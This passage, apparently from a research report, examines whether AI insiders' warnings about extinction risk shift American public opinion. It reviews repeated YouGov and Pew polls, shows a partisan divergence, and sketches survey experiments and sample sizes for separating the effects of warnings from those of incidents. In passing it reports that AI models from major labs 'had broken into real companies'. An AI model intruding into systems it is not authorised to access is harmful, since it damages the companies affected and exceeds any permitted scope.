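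Prior knowledge made a large difference. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. This fits the Forecasting Research Institute's result, since people who have already heard the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again. But the audience chose to attend and was already very worried, and there was no comparison group. Some may have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted, and nobody knows how many held the same view a month later.

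Many researchers who build AI are also new to these arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee-fetching robot.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that appeals to experts might change people's beliefs only slightly. In 2022 van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments in which people read that scientists agree about a contested subject, mainly climate change or genetically modified food. The message raised people's estimate of how much scientists agree by about half a standard deviation, but their own belief in the facts by only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

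A similar message about AI would probably have less effect, because there is no consensus to report. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. It would be accurate to tell people that many experts take the danger seriously, but not that they agree on its size.

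Belief in the risk also does not lead directly to support for a policy. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which analyses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, found that people who saw more risk were more likely to support slowing AI or banning some of it. People who trusted the government were more likely to favour regulation, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. The survey questioned everyone only once, so it cannot show whether fear leads people to support regulation or whether people who dislike the companies are more willing to believe in the danger.

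### Polls that repeat a question

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run opinion data on AI is rare. The best series on extinction comes from the polling firm YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. It first asked in April 2023, days after the pause letter (YouGov, 2023), and again that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives the 2024 figure, and Longterm Wiki gives the one for mid-2025.

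| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| Mid-2025 | not given | 43% |

The April 2023 poll first asked about a pause and mentioned "profound risks to society", which could have alarmed people. YouGov checked this with a modified survey later that month and got much the same result.

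Concern fell slightly in the months when Hinton left Google and the extinction statement appeared, and fell further in 2024, the year of the OpenAI resignations and the letter on the right to warn. The warnings did not produce a lasting rise in concern, though it might have fallen more without them. Concern recovered in 2025, well before Coxon's thread.

By September 2026, there was a political split behind the average. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If insiders' warnings alone had caused the rise, conservatives would probably have become more worried too.

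Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that the parties had begun to diverge earlier. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The figures for each party include independents who lean towards it.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
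| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Pew's latest survey, of 3,488 adults, ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the July letter. Overall concern had hardly changed in three years because Democrats became more worried while Republicans became less so. Most of this change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, which suggests that many people were following their political side. The large rise between 2022 and 2023 followed both ChatGPT and the pause letter, so this series cannot separate their effects.

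A single dramatic poll is even harder to interpret. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey that Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September, days after Coxon resigned. It found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought this almost certain. Concern was already widespread before the resignation. In October 2025, 53% told YouGov that this outcome was likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The ten-point gap does not measure a rise in concern, because the two polls offered different answer options.

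Only 48% in the Politico poll wanted to pause AI development, and 31% wanted it to continue. Milder measures are more popular. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Support for standards is presumably higher than concern about survival because standards also help with ordinary harms. None of these questions measures how important AI is to people compared with other issues, since a person can fear extinction and still vote based on food prices.

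### Separating the causes

Other developments were pushing opinion in the same direction in 2026. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real companies. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities had risen from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). People were also fighting data centres near their homes, and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes this as a source of opposition separate from the fear of extinction. Candidates in the midterm elections talked about all of these issues.

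Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026. For the first time, a majority of that age group also said they were more concerned than excited about AI. Young people may have heard the warnings from the labs, but they were also looking for their first jobs, which could explain the change instead.

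An experiment could separate the effect of warnings from the effect of incidents. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a warning from an AI company employee, a factual account of the Hugging Face attack, both, or an unrelated article. They could measure the warning's own effect by comparing everyone who read it with everyone who did not, and use the group that read both to test whether an incident makes a warning more convincing. They could also attribute the same warning to a blogger for some readers, to test whether it matters that the author is an insider. Other groups could read stories about jobs and data centres.

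*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* surveyed people before and after they read a packet of articles like those they might find online. Researchers studying warnings could use the same procedure, but they would also need to separate three outcomes. They could ask people for the probability of a catastrophe, have them divide a fixed budget between AI safety and causes such as health care, and ask whether they support a particular law after hearing what it would cost.

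Suppose half of those who read no warning support a pause. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of five percentage points, the researchers would need about 1,600 people who read the warning and 1,600 who did not, or 800 in each of the four main groups. Testing whether the incident changes the warning's effect by five points would take four times as many people, about 12,800 in total. The researchers would also have to question the same people again after a week and after several months, so they would need to recruit more at the start to allow for dropouts.

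Reading an article in a survey is still different from hearing about a resignation from friends and on the news. To measure the effect of hearing about it that way, researchers need people whose views they recorded beforehand. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) would help because it reports a national panel's answers to the same questions in February to March and June to July 2026, with about 1,300 people each time. Another round could show how opinion changed after the summer, but it would capture the combined effects of the incidents, the letter and the election campaign.

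A survey that questions a fresh random sample every day could better measure whether a warning changes minds. When an unexpected warning appears in a week without other AI news, people who answered the day before are a fair comparison for those who answered the day after. Amodei called for slower progress the weekend after Coxon's thread, so researchers would have had about three days to measure the thread's effect on its own.
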